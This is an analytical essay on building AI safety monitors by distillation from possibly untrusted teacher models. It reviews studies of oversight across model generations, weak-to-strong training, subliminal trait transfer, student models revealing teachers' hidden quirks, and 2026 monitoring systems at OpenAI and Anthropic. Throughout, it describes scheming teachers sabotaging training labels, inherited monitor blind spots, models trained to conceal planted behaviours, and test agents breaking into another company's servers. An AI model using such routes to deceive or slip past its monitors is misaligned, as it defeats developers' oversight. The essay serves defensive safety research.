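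A weak model may be more useful as a critic than as a judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a large model answer a question, a small one criticise the answer, and the large one revise it. With a critic of 3.8 billion parameters, a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions. But when the researchers reused critiques that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one, and gave the large model 16 attempts at each science question, it did slightly worse than with no critique.

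In this experiment, the large model decided what to do with the criticism. That helps an honest but mistaken teacher, but a scheming one could ignore any criticism of its false labels. Jin and colleagues then trained the large model on the critiques, keeping only those that had led to a correct answer. Developers can't apply that filter to well-hidden sabotage, because they don't have the correct answers to check against.

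People can also check the labels, but random audits are expensive when false labels are rare, and even expert reviewers often miss subtle sabotage.

### A teacher from another developer

Using another company's model as the teacher is the simplest way to make the teacher and the agent less alike. This weakens the second premise and should also reduce subliminal learning if the student's base model is unrelated to the teacher's. But the developer has to either send transcripts of its internal work to another company, possibly a competitor, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The developer also knows less about how the other company trained its model, so it has less evidence that the model can be trusted.

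This arrangement relies on the two companies' models making different mistakes, but strong models from different companies often make the same ones. A developer might hope to reduce the problem by using two teachers and keeping only the labels they agree on. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested this kind of filter on multiple-choice questions, with two weak teachers and a stronger student. It measured the student's improvement from training on the teachers' answers as a share of its improvement from training on correct answers. Filtering raised this share from 12% to 39% for a 13-billion-parameter OLMo student, but lowered it from 87% to 75% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. Agreement between teachers is therefore an unreliable sign of a useful label, even when neither has a motive to deceive.

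### Passing trust from one generation to the next

The fourth arrangement is meant to spare the developer the choice between a weak judge and an untrusted one. The developer starts with a model weak enough to trust and uses it to oversee a slightly stronger model. If this works, the developer then trusts the stronger model to oversee the next one.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the backdoor game, proposed an influential version of this idea with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in 2018. They called it iterated amplification. A person takes a hard question, breaks it into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The person and the copies together can answer questions that neither could answer alone, which is the amplification. The developer then trains a new model to give the combined answer directly, and repeats the process with that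 model. If $H$ is the person and $X_t$ is the model in round $t$, then

$$X_{t+1} = \text{Distil}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, X_t)\big).$$

For example, to label a transcript of ten hours' work, the person might ask one copy of the model which files the agent changed, another whether any change affected a test, and a third whether the closing report matches the files. The person combines their answers into a verdict, and the next model is trained to reach such verdicts in one step, so it can answer bigger questions in the next round.

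The process isn't purely circular, because a person takes part in every round, but it relies on two assumptions that may be false. One is that the question can be broken into parts that the current model can judge, which may not work if an act looks harmful only in context. The other is that distillation preserves good judgement on cases nobody checks. If the first model consistently excuses some type of act and the person doesn't notice, the second model will learn to excuse it too and will supply that answer in the next round. The 2018 experiments used only small algorithmic problems, so they don't show how serious this would be in judging an agent's conduct.

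Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight across generations would succeed against a model trying to defeat it. They gave each model a rating for each role in each game, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer is rated $G$ and the adversary $A$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(A-G)/400}} .$$

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. If oversight takes $n$ steps, it has to succeed at every one, so its overall probability of success is the product $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$.

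Whether small steps help depends on who has the advantage when overseer and adversary have equal general ability. Suppose that the final model is 800 points stronger than the first overseer in general ability, that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and that an overseer is rated 400 points above an adversary of equal general ability. Overseeing the final model in a single step would succeed about 9% of the time. Four equal steps would raise this to 33%, because each overseer would face an opponent only slightly stronger than itself. Eight steps would lower it to 27%, because the smaller gaps would no longer make up for the extra chances to fail. Without the 400-point advantage, a single step would be best, but it would succeed only about 1% of the time.

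For their own games, Engels and colleagues assumed that the final model was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and chose the best number of steps for each game. They estimated success rates of 51.7% for the debates, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the planted flaws and 9.4% for the escape story. The debate figure is little better than chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

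These numbers assume an adversary at every step, so they don't mean that oversight would usually fail in practice. They also come from lines fitted to the ratings rather than from games played over several generations. In the games with planted flaws that the models actually played, even the strongest adversaries did not do much better than 50% against the weakest reviewers. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, and the researchers acknowledge that dependencies between them could make the errors grow or shrink.

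Dependence would probably make things worse for a chain of monitors, because an overseer that inherits its predecessor's blind spot has no advantage over an adversary there, however small each step in the chain is.

### Whether trust survives untrusted labels

A distilled monitor is usually a trusted student model that has learned from an untrusted teacher. Whether the student is still trusted after training depends on why the developer trusted it before.

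If a developer trusts a small model because it is weak, that trust mostly survives training on a teacher's labels. The model is still small, and learning the narrow skill of labelling transcripts is unlikely to make it capable of scheming. Distilling a wider range of skills to make a trusted model stronger is more worrying. Trust based on a model's origin is harder to maintain, because the model's history now includes the teacher. The developer also has to repeat any earlier tests, since training has changed the model. Even repeating them may not be enough, because Luo and colleagues' student models did better on ordinary safety tests while acquiring their teacher's backdoor.

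A student model that has learned from its teacher to excuse some kind of sabotage will let a schemer get away with it, without scheming itself. The student still meets the definition of a trusted model, but it is no longer an independent check on its teacher. A monitor needs to be both trusted and independent, and a developer who calls a model trusted because it is small has established only the first.

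A developer can limit the damage by keeping an untouched copy of the small model. Its judgements may be weaker than the trained copy's, but they don't come from the teacher.

### Weak teachers and strong students

A developer could instead have a weak, trusted model label the examples and train a strong model on those labels. The strong model may already be able to recognise, say, a security flaw, and need the labels only to learn that the developer wants such flaws flagged. If so, it can outperform the weak one rather than copy its errors, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization.

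OpenAI researchers released the first large study of this in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained larger models on the results. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}} ,$$

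where the strong ceiling is the same large model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra term in the loss that rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. In reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of several chatbot answers people will prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. That is discouraging for monitoring, because reward modelling is the task in the study most like judging an agent's behaviour.

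The extra term is also a problem when the student is untrusted. It improves accuracy by giving the strong model's own judgements more weight against the trusted labels, which makes the final verdicts depend more on the untrusted model. That is sensible if the student is honest and more accurate than its teacher, but a developer who was sure of that wouldn't need a weak teacher.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues (2026) got better results by choosing which of the weak teacher's labels to use. They trained a small network, which they call a trust function, to estimate the probability that a teacher's answer is correct, based on the teacher's internal activity as it finishes the answer. ("Trust" here refers to accuracy, not to whether the teacher is scheming.) After training it on questions with known answers, they used it to select the most reliable answers to other questions.

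In one test, a teacher with 1 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions with 43.1% accuracy. Its student, with 13 billion parameters, scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on a random sample of the teacher's answers, and 80.9% after training on the selected answers. Training on correct answers raised its score only slightly higher, to 81.2%. Across eight pairs of teacher and student, training on the selected answers was as good as training on correct ones in five, significantly better in one and worse in two.

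The labels didn't all have to be right. In one of the mathematics experiments, 31% of the selected answers were wrong, but students still got more than 90% of the improvement that correct answers would have given them. These mistakes were probably more varied than the consistent errors that give a monitor a blind spot.

A trust function also needs examples with known answers, although these can come from a different set of questions. It worked well on new questions in the same format, and less well when the task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A developer could train one on staged sabotage and hope that it also works on real sabotage. The format would be the same, but the teacher's errors on kinds of sabotage nobody had thought to stage might be quite different from the errors the trust function had learned to recognise.

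Both studies also tried chains of models, each labelling data for the next. Burns and colleagues found that this improved results on chess puzzles, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the gains built up from one student to the next. These results are encouraging for oversight across generations of models, but none of the models in these chains was trying to mislead its successor. Weak-to-strong teaching removes the untrusted teacher, but the resulting monitor is still untrusted, because a scheming student could learn which verdicts its teacher wanted, give them throughout training, and judge differently later.

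### What developers did in 2026

The largest developers have not relied on small, trusted monitors alone. In March, OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read each session after it ended and sent suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). People therefore checked only the sessions that OpenAI's own model had flagged.

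By October OpenAI had built a larger system, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) presents as a series of layers. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A model-based reviewer then examines the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigative agent looks into anything the reviewer flags. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with other records before the system alerts a person.

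OpenAI is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* adds that reinforcement learning runs for frontier models, and all internal traffic from the coding agent Codex, go straight to the reviewer. The random sample can expose a blind spot in the probes only if the reviewer doesn't share it.

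OpenAI tests the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and attempts by testers to find weaknesses. The recorded incidents are useful because people can tell that something went wrong without relying on a model's judgement. In July, agents in an internal test broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI replayed the record through its new monitors, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. However, an incident that people have already discovered is probably easier to detect than one that a model has hidden.

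Anthropic's arrangement is closer to oversight by an earlier generation. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists two monitors. Claude Opus 4.6 reads all the extended reasoning and output from common agent software, and Claude Opus 4.8 reads a quarter of the consequential actions that common coding agents take, along with the prompts that led to them. Both are probably weaker than the strongest models in the report, Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not push capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model in May.

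A monitor isn't trusted in the strict sense just because it is weaker than the model it watches. Opus 4.6 was a frontier model only six months earlier, and METR was uncertain about the claim that it could not hide misaligned goals. One reason to rely on it is that Anthropic has had longer to study it. Another is that it would need both a motive and the skill to protect a newer model. But it is closely related to the models it monitors, so it may share some of their faults even if it has no motive to protect them.

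Anthropic's monitors work from a prompt, so they don't need a labelled training set of their own. OpenAI's probes do, because a classifier has to learn from labelled examples. If the labels came from human investigators or from incidents with known outcomes, the first premise of the circularity argument fails for the probes, but if they came from a GPT model, the probes could have inherited its blind spots. Business Today describes what the probes look for but not who or what labelled their training examples. An outsider would need to know that, as well as the layout of the system, to judge how independent the lowest layer is.

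Outside review of these systems has also been limited. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. Its report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is not an independent check in the sense used here.

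According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. The reassuring part of that judgement depends heavily on what models can't yet do. After one of its researchers spent weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, METR similarly concluded in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that defeating the monitors "would be very hard for current models". That conclusion depends on the models' ability, so it could stop being true with the next generation even if the monitors stayed as good as they are. OpenAI acknowledged in December that the evidence behind its confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

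## Testing a teacher by examining its student

A misaligned teacher that recognises tests may pass every audit, but a student trained on its outputs may be easier to examine. Suppose a developer distils an untrusted model into a weaker, trusted one. If the teacher's misalignment passes to the student, the student may be too weak to hide it, and an audit that finds it there is also evidence that the teacher is misaligned. If the misalignment doesn't pass, the trusted model becomes more capable and can still be trusted. Prasanna and colleagues call this argument the distillation double bind, because both outcomes seem bad for a misaligned teacher.

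The test fails to expose a misaligned teacher if the student inherits both the misalignment and enough ability to conceal it. The argument assumes that models below some level of capability can't evade an audit, but distillation also makes the student more capable and could lift it above that level. Prasanna and colleagues consider such a student particularly dangerous as a monitor. Its developer would trust it and so have less reason to check its verdicts, and it might be monitoring the model whose aims it had inherited. It could also do harm simply by not flagging a bad act.

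Let $t$ be the probability that a misaligned teacher makes its student misaligned, and $h$ the probability that a misaligned student passes its audit. A misaligned teacher then produces a misaligned student that passes the audit with probability $th$. If $t$ is 50% and $h$ is 10%, the teacher has a 50% chance of producing a benign student, a 45% chance of being exposed by a student that fails the audit, and a 5% chance of producing a misaligned student that passes.

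A clean audit of the student is still weaker evidence about the teacher than these numbers might suggest, because the developer would also see a clean audit if the teacher were misaligned but hadn't passed its misalignment to the student. If the audit never raised false alarms, a clean result would lower a 10% probability that the teacher is misaligned to only about 5.8%.

### Greenblatt's 2025 proposal

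Ryan Greenblatt set out much of the idea in June 2025, in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*. The proposal concerns a powerful model, the teacher, that may have become misaligned during reinforcement learning, for example because its training rewarded it for exploiting flaws in the scoring. The developer would train a weaker model, the student, on records of the teacher's work. The student might be the teacher's own base model. This training costs far less than the original reinforcement learning, so the developer could try several versions.

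The main hope is that the developer can choose the student's training data. The original training had to use whatever tasks made the model capable, including ones that taught it bad habits. Once that model exists, the developer can have it demonstrate its skills on tasks where it behaves well, filter out the remaining bad examples, and train the student on the rest. A more speculative hope is that the student would imitate a range of possible schemers instead of becoming a single coherent one. Some of those schemers would follow poor strategies, which the developer could detect.

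The post lists several ways this could fail:

- The records may contain misbehaviour too subtle to filter out, such as sabotage of safety research or data that a scheming teacher has deliberately poisoned.
- Even harmless records may reveal so much about the teacher that training recreates its internal structure, including its misalignment. Cloud and colleagues reported an example of this, subliminal learning, the following month.
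- The original cause of the misalignment may still be present. If training a capable model to perform well tends to produce a schemer, the student may become one too. Greenblatt considers this case close to hopeless.

Greenblatt also suggests questioning the student during training. If hidden sabotage in the records makes the student misaligned, there may be a period when it understands the sabotage but isn't yet inclined to lie about it. The developer could save the most suspicious records for late in training to make that period easier to find. The student's answers alone probably wouldn't convince sceptics, but they could lead people to records where the sabotage is obvious once pointed out.

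Unlike a typical distilled monitor, Greenblatt's student is about as large as its teacher and is meant to recover nearly all of its abilities.

### Students that reveal what their teachers hide

Prasanna and colleagues tested the two halves of the bind separately in October 2026. For the first half, which they call distillation for incrimination, the teachers had to be hiding something. The team used models from AuditBench, which have planted behaviours called quirks. According to Anthropic, the models often described their quirks when asked, so its researchers trained them further not to.

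The experiment used 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a different quirk. One slightly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another always flattered the user. Researchers had planted the quirks by training the models on documents about a fictional AI that had them.

Each teacher answered ordinary chat requests. The student, a copy of Llama-3.3-70B with no quirk, learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 20 most likely next tokens. The researchers then asked teachers and students 50 questions, such as what made them different from other AI assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each answer described the quirk. The confession rate is the share of answers that did.

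The students confessed much more often than the teachers. Under the most direct of three prompts, which told the model that it had a special goal and must state it plainly, the mean confession rate was 22% for teachers and 65% for students. The rates were 7% and 40% under a prompt that asked for openness about a secret goal, and 4% and 16% under one that gave the model only a name and a developer.

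The student figures come from the best of 35 checkpoints saved during training, which could inflate them. When the researchers gave the teachers the same statistical advantage, the teachers' rate under the direct prompt rose only to about 26%.

A student might also invent a confession because the prompt requires one. To check this, the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher that had no quirk. For 12 of the 14 quirks, the student's answers matched the description at most 1.5% of the time. The rate was 16.5% for each of the other two, self-promotion and wanting users to become emotionally attached. Part of that came from the prompt, since the untrained model already gave matching answers 6.5% and 9% of the time, respectively.

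False alarms are a bigger problem for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. The researchers gave another copy of Sonnet 4.5 a sample of answers and asked it to name the hidden behaviour, if there was one. From three answers under the direct prompt, it identified at least the right topic 78% of the time for students and 38% for teachers. But given 50 answers from the harmless teacher's student, it correctly concluded that there was no quirk only 18% of the time. With that error rate, an auditor's finding that a student has some hidden aim would raise the probability of a misaligned teacher only from 10% to about 12%, even if every misaligned teacher led to that finding. The specific goal the auditor names is more useful evidence, because the goals it invented were mostly vague ones about keeping users engaged.

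### How the quirk reaches the student

The student could have learned its quirk from answers in which the teacher displayed it. That would limit the method, because a dangerous teacher might misbehave too rarely for the training data to show it. The researchers therefore removed every answer in which a model detected the quirk and trained new students on the rest. They used only the text of the answers, because the teacher's probabilities might still have revealed the quirk. The confession rates did not change significantly.

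One quirk offers particularly good evidence of subliminal learning. The teacher became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the training data contained only single replies, which can't show enthusiasm growing. The student still described the quirk in more than 80% of its answers, compared with 22.5% for its teacher.

The results depended heavily on the student's base model and on how the teacher had learned to keep its secret:

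| How the teacher learned to hide its quirk | Student | Teacher's mean confession rate | Student's mean confession rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 65% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-70B, with the same pretrained base | 22% | 63% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B, with a different base | 22% | 18% |
| Kahneman–Tversky optimization | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 7% |

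The 8-billion-parameter student confessed less often than the teachers. It was smaller and had a different base model, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two differences, but earlier work on subliminal learning suggests that the base model matters a lot.

This result undermines the original plan, in which the student was an unrelated weaker model. Prasanna and colleagues now suggest distilling the teacher into its own earlier checkpoint, from before reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that this change weakens the proposal, because an early version of a very capable model may already have some of the skills needed to evade an audit.

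The last row of the table has two possible explanations. Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which trains a model on answers marked as good or bad, may have taught the teachers to conceal their quirks more strongly, and the concealment may have passed to the students. Or it may have left the teachers with little internal knowledge of their quirks to pass on. The researchers prefer the second explanation. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words named the quirk 32–41% of the time for teachers trained by supervised fine-tuning and 5–6% of the time for those trained by Kahneman–Tversky optimization. But the researchers can't rule out stronger concealment.

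There are signs that students can also learn concealment from their teachers. For several quirks, the students' confession rate rose early in training and later fell. The fall largely disappeared when the teachers had never learned to hide their quirks. The students had probably learned the quirk first and learned to hide it afterwards, which would mean that longer training made the test less likely to expose the teacher's quirk. A developer who tested only the final student could miss the best evidence, which would have come from earlier in training.

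The direct prompt produced no confessions for one of the quirks most relevant to safety, in which the teacher put exploitable flaws into the reward functions it wrote for training other models.

These experiments don't test the double bind. The teachers denied their quirks because researchers had trained them to, not because they could recognise an audit and reason about how to pass it. The results show that a student can pick up knowledge of a quirk more readily than a trained habit of denying it. For the double bind to hold, students would have to pick up misalignment more readily than the skills of a capable deceiver.

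### Keeping the skill and losing the trait

The second experiment concerned the other half of the dilemma, which Prasanna and colleagues call distillation for capabilities. The teacher, Qwen3-30B, was better at mathematics than the student, Llama-3.3-70B. The teacher was instructed to love owls, wolves or elephants, as a stand-in for misalignment. The student was trained on the teacher's answers to chat requests (60% of the data) and olympiad mathematics problems (40%), after filters had removed anything about the animal.

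Ordinary distillation passed on both the skill and the preference. The researchers then tried several ways to keep only the skill:

| Training data | Answers naming the teacher's animal | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before distillation) | 1% | 40% |
| 16,000 examples, used once | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, used 16 times | 2% | about the same |
| Reworded questions, original answers | 22% | 78% |
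| Answers reworded a section at a time | 11% | 73% |
| Answers reworded as a whole | 5% | 53% |

Repeating fewer examples worked best of the methods in the table. The number of training steps stayed the same, so the student saw the same amount of text but less variety. The researchers suspect that it memorised particular wordings instead of learning the hidden pattern. That fits Nief and colleagues' idea that a student acquires a preference when it can't easily memorise the teacher's numbers, but neither study has established the mechanism. Whether the method would work for a more complicated trait than an animal preference is also unknown.

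Rewording the whole answer removed much of the useful reasoning along with the preference, partly because the rewritten solutions were often much shorter. Replacing up to 20% of the teacher's data with the student's own reduced the preference and the skill together, so the trade-off was no better than with ordinary distillation.

Inoculation prompting also worked. During training, the developer instructs the student to love the animal, so the student can learn the preference as a response to the instruction instead of adopting it. The developer removes the instruction afterwards. This preserved the gains in mathematics, but it suppressed the preference well only if the instruction was specific enough. Telling the student that it loved animals in general didn't work well. A developer worried about an unknown form of misalignment wouldn't know what instruction to write.

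About 15% of the measured improvement in mathematics came from the student learning to format its answers correctly. This affected all the methods, so it doesn't change how they compare.

### Other methods of limiting transfer

The simplest precaution is to use a student with a different base model, but this is not always enough. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million lists of numbers. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and a Llama student in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that preferences for three animals did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. Yet the 34% result in Prasanna and colleagues' experiment was for transfer from Qwen to Llama. This transfer may have occurred because the data were chat and mathematics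 instead of numbers.

A developer can also change the training procedure. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$L = L_{\text{teacher}} + \lambda(s)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{student}) .$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The weight $\lambda(s)$ stays at its full value for the first of three passes through the training data, then falls steadily to zero. In tests on five small models that learned from worked mathematics solutions, the penalty cut the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. The average gain in mathematics fell only slightly, from 23.0 points to 22.2, although one Llama model lost 7.3 points of its gain. Applying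 the penalty only late in training worked less well.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a more selective penalty. It measures how far the student has moved in the direction of a particular trait and applies the penalty only when that movement leaves a permitted range. With a teacher instructed to be misaligned, this reduced the student's rate of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of performance on its main task. As with inoculation prompting, though, the developer has to know the trait beforehand.

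*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* tries to remove that requirement with a method called STIFLE. The teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the developer trains a separate copy of the same base model on each. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while useful skills should vary with the task. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ is the matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

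$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert} .$$

In the simplest case, where the trait and the skill don't overlap, this divides each part of the average change by its variance. Suppose the skill has an average of 3 and a variance of 1, while the trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The skill has the larger average, but after the division the skill scores 3 and the trait scores 100.

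The researchers tested STIFLE on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B. They used nine tasks to estimate the direction in the model's weights that corresponds to the preference, then used it to remove the preference from a model trained on a tenth task, with almost no loss of performance. Pushing the weights much further along the same direction made the animal appear in the model's answers to unrelated questions, which shows how a developer might identify an unknown trait. But STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, and the researchers have not tested it on traits that appear only in some situations, such as backdoors.

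### Whether the bind holds for a monitor that only gives verdicts

The double bind is much weaker for a narrow monitor, because the monitor doesn't need any skill to conceal a blind spot. A chatbot with a secret aim has to recognise suspicious questions and keep up a pretence. A monitor that has learned to treat some kind of sabotage as harmless simply gives the verdict it learned, so it passes any test that leaves out that kind of sabotage. The probability $h$ that it passes an audit therefore depends on the auditor's test cases, and the student's weakness offers little protection. If $h$ is 90% instead of 10%, a misaligned teacher escapes 45% of the time, and a clean audit of the student lowers the probability that the teacher is misaligned only from 10% to 9.5%.

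A monitor that returns only a verdict also gives an auditor less to examine. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) points out that an auditor can compare a classifier's explanation with the input, but can't do this with a bare label. A monitor built from a language model may still be able to answer questions, but it has probably learned little about its teacher's aims that it could describe. The students in the confession experiment learned from whole answers, with 20 probabilities for every token, whereas a set of 97,000 two-way verdicts contains at most 97,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. Magistrali and colleagues did pass on a simple preference, such as favouring cats, with one bit per example, and a second round of training strengthened it in some cases, but a student would have to learn much more than that to explain a hidden plan.

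The methods that preserve a skill while blocking a trait rely on the skill being visible in the data and the trait being hidden. False labels are part of the visible data, so these methods would tend to preserve them too. STIFLE would probably miss a teacher's habit of excusing sabotage, because that habit is part of the labelling task and might not affect the teacher's work on other tasks.

Training the student on fewer examples might help by accident. If 150 of 97,000 labels are false, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only one or two of them, and the student may fall back on its original judgement for that type of act. But sampling would also discard nearly all the correct examples of other rare harms.

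A developer could instead train two students. The first would share the teacher's base model, learn from the teacher's ordinary conversations, and be used only for questioning. The second would be the monitor, which would have a different base model and learn only from the teacher's verdicts. If the first student kept describing the same specific aim, the developer would know which of the monitor's training labels people should recheck.

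Examining the student would work best when the teacher has an aim and some internal knowledge of it. When Prasanna and colleagues distilled a model with a backdoor on data that never triggered it, the student did not acquire the backdoor. Students also revealed little when their teachers seemed to know little about their own quirks. If a teacher excuses some kind of sabotage out of habit rather than to serve an aim, its student might therefore have nothing to reveal when questioned, even though the teacher's labels gave the monitor a blind spot.
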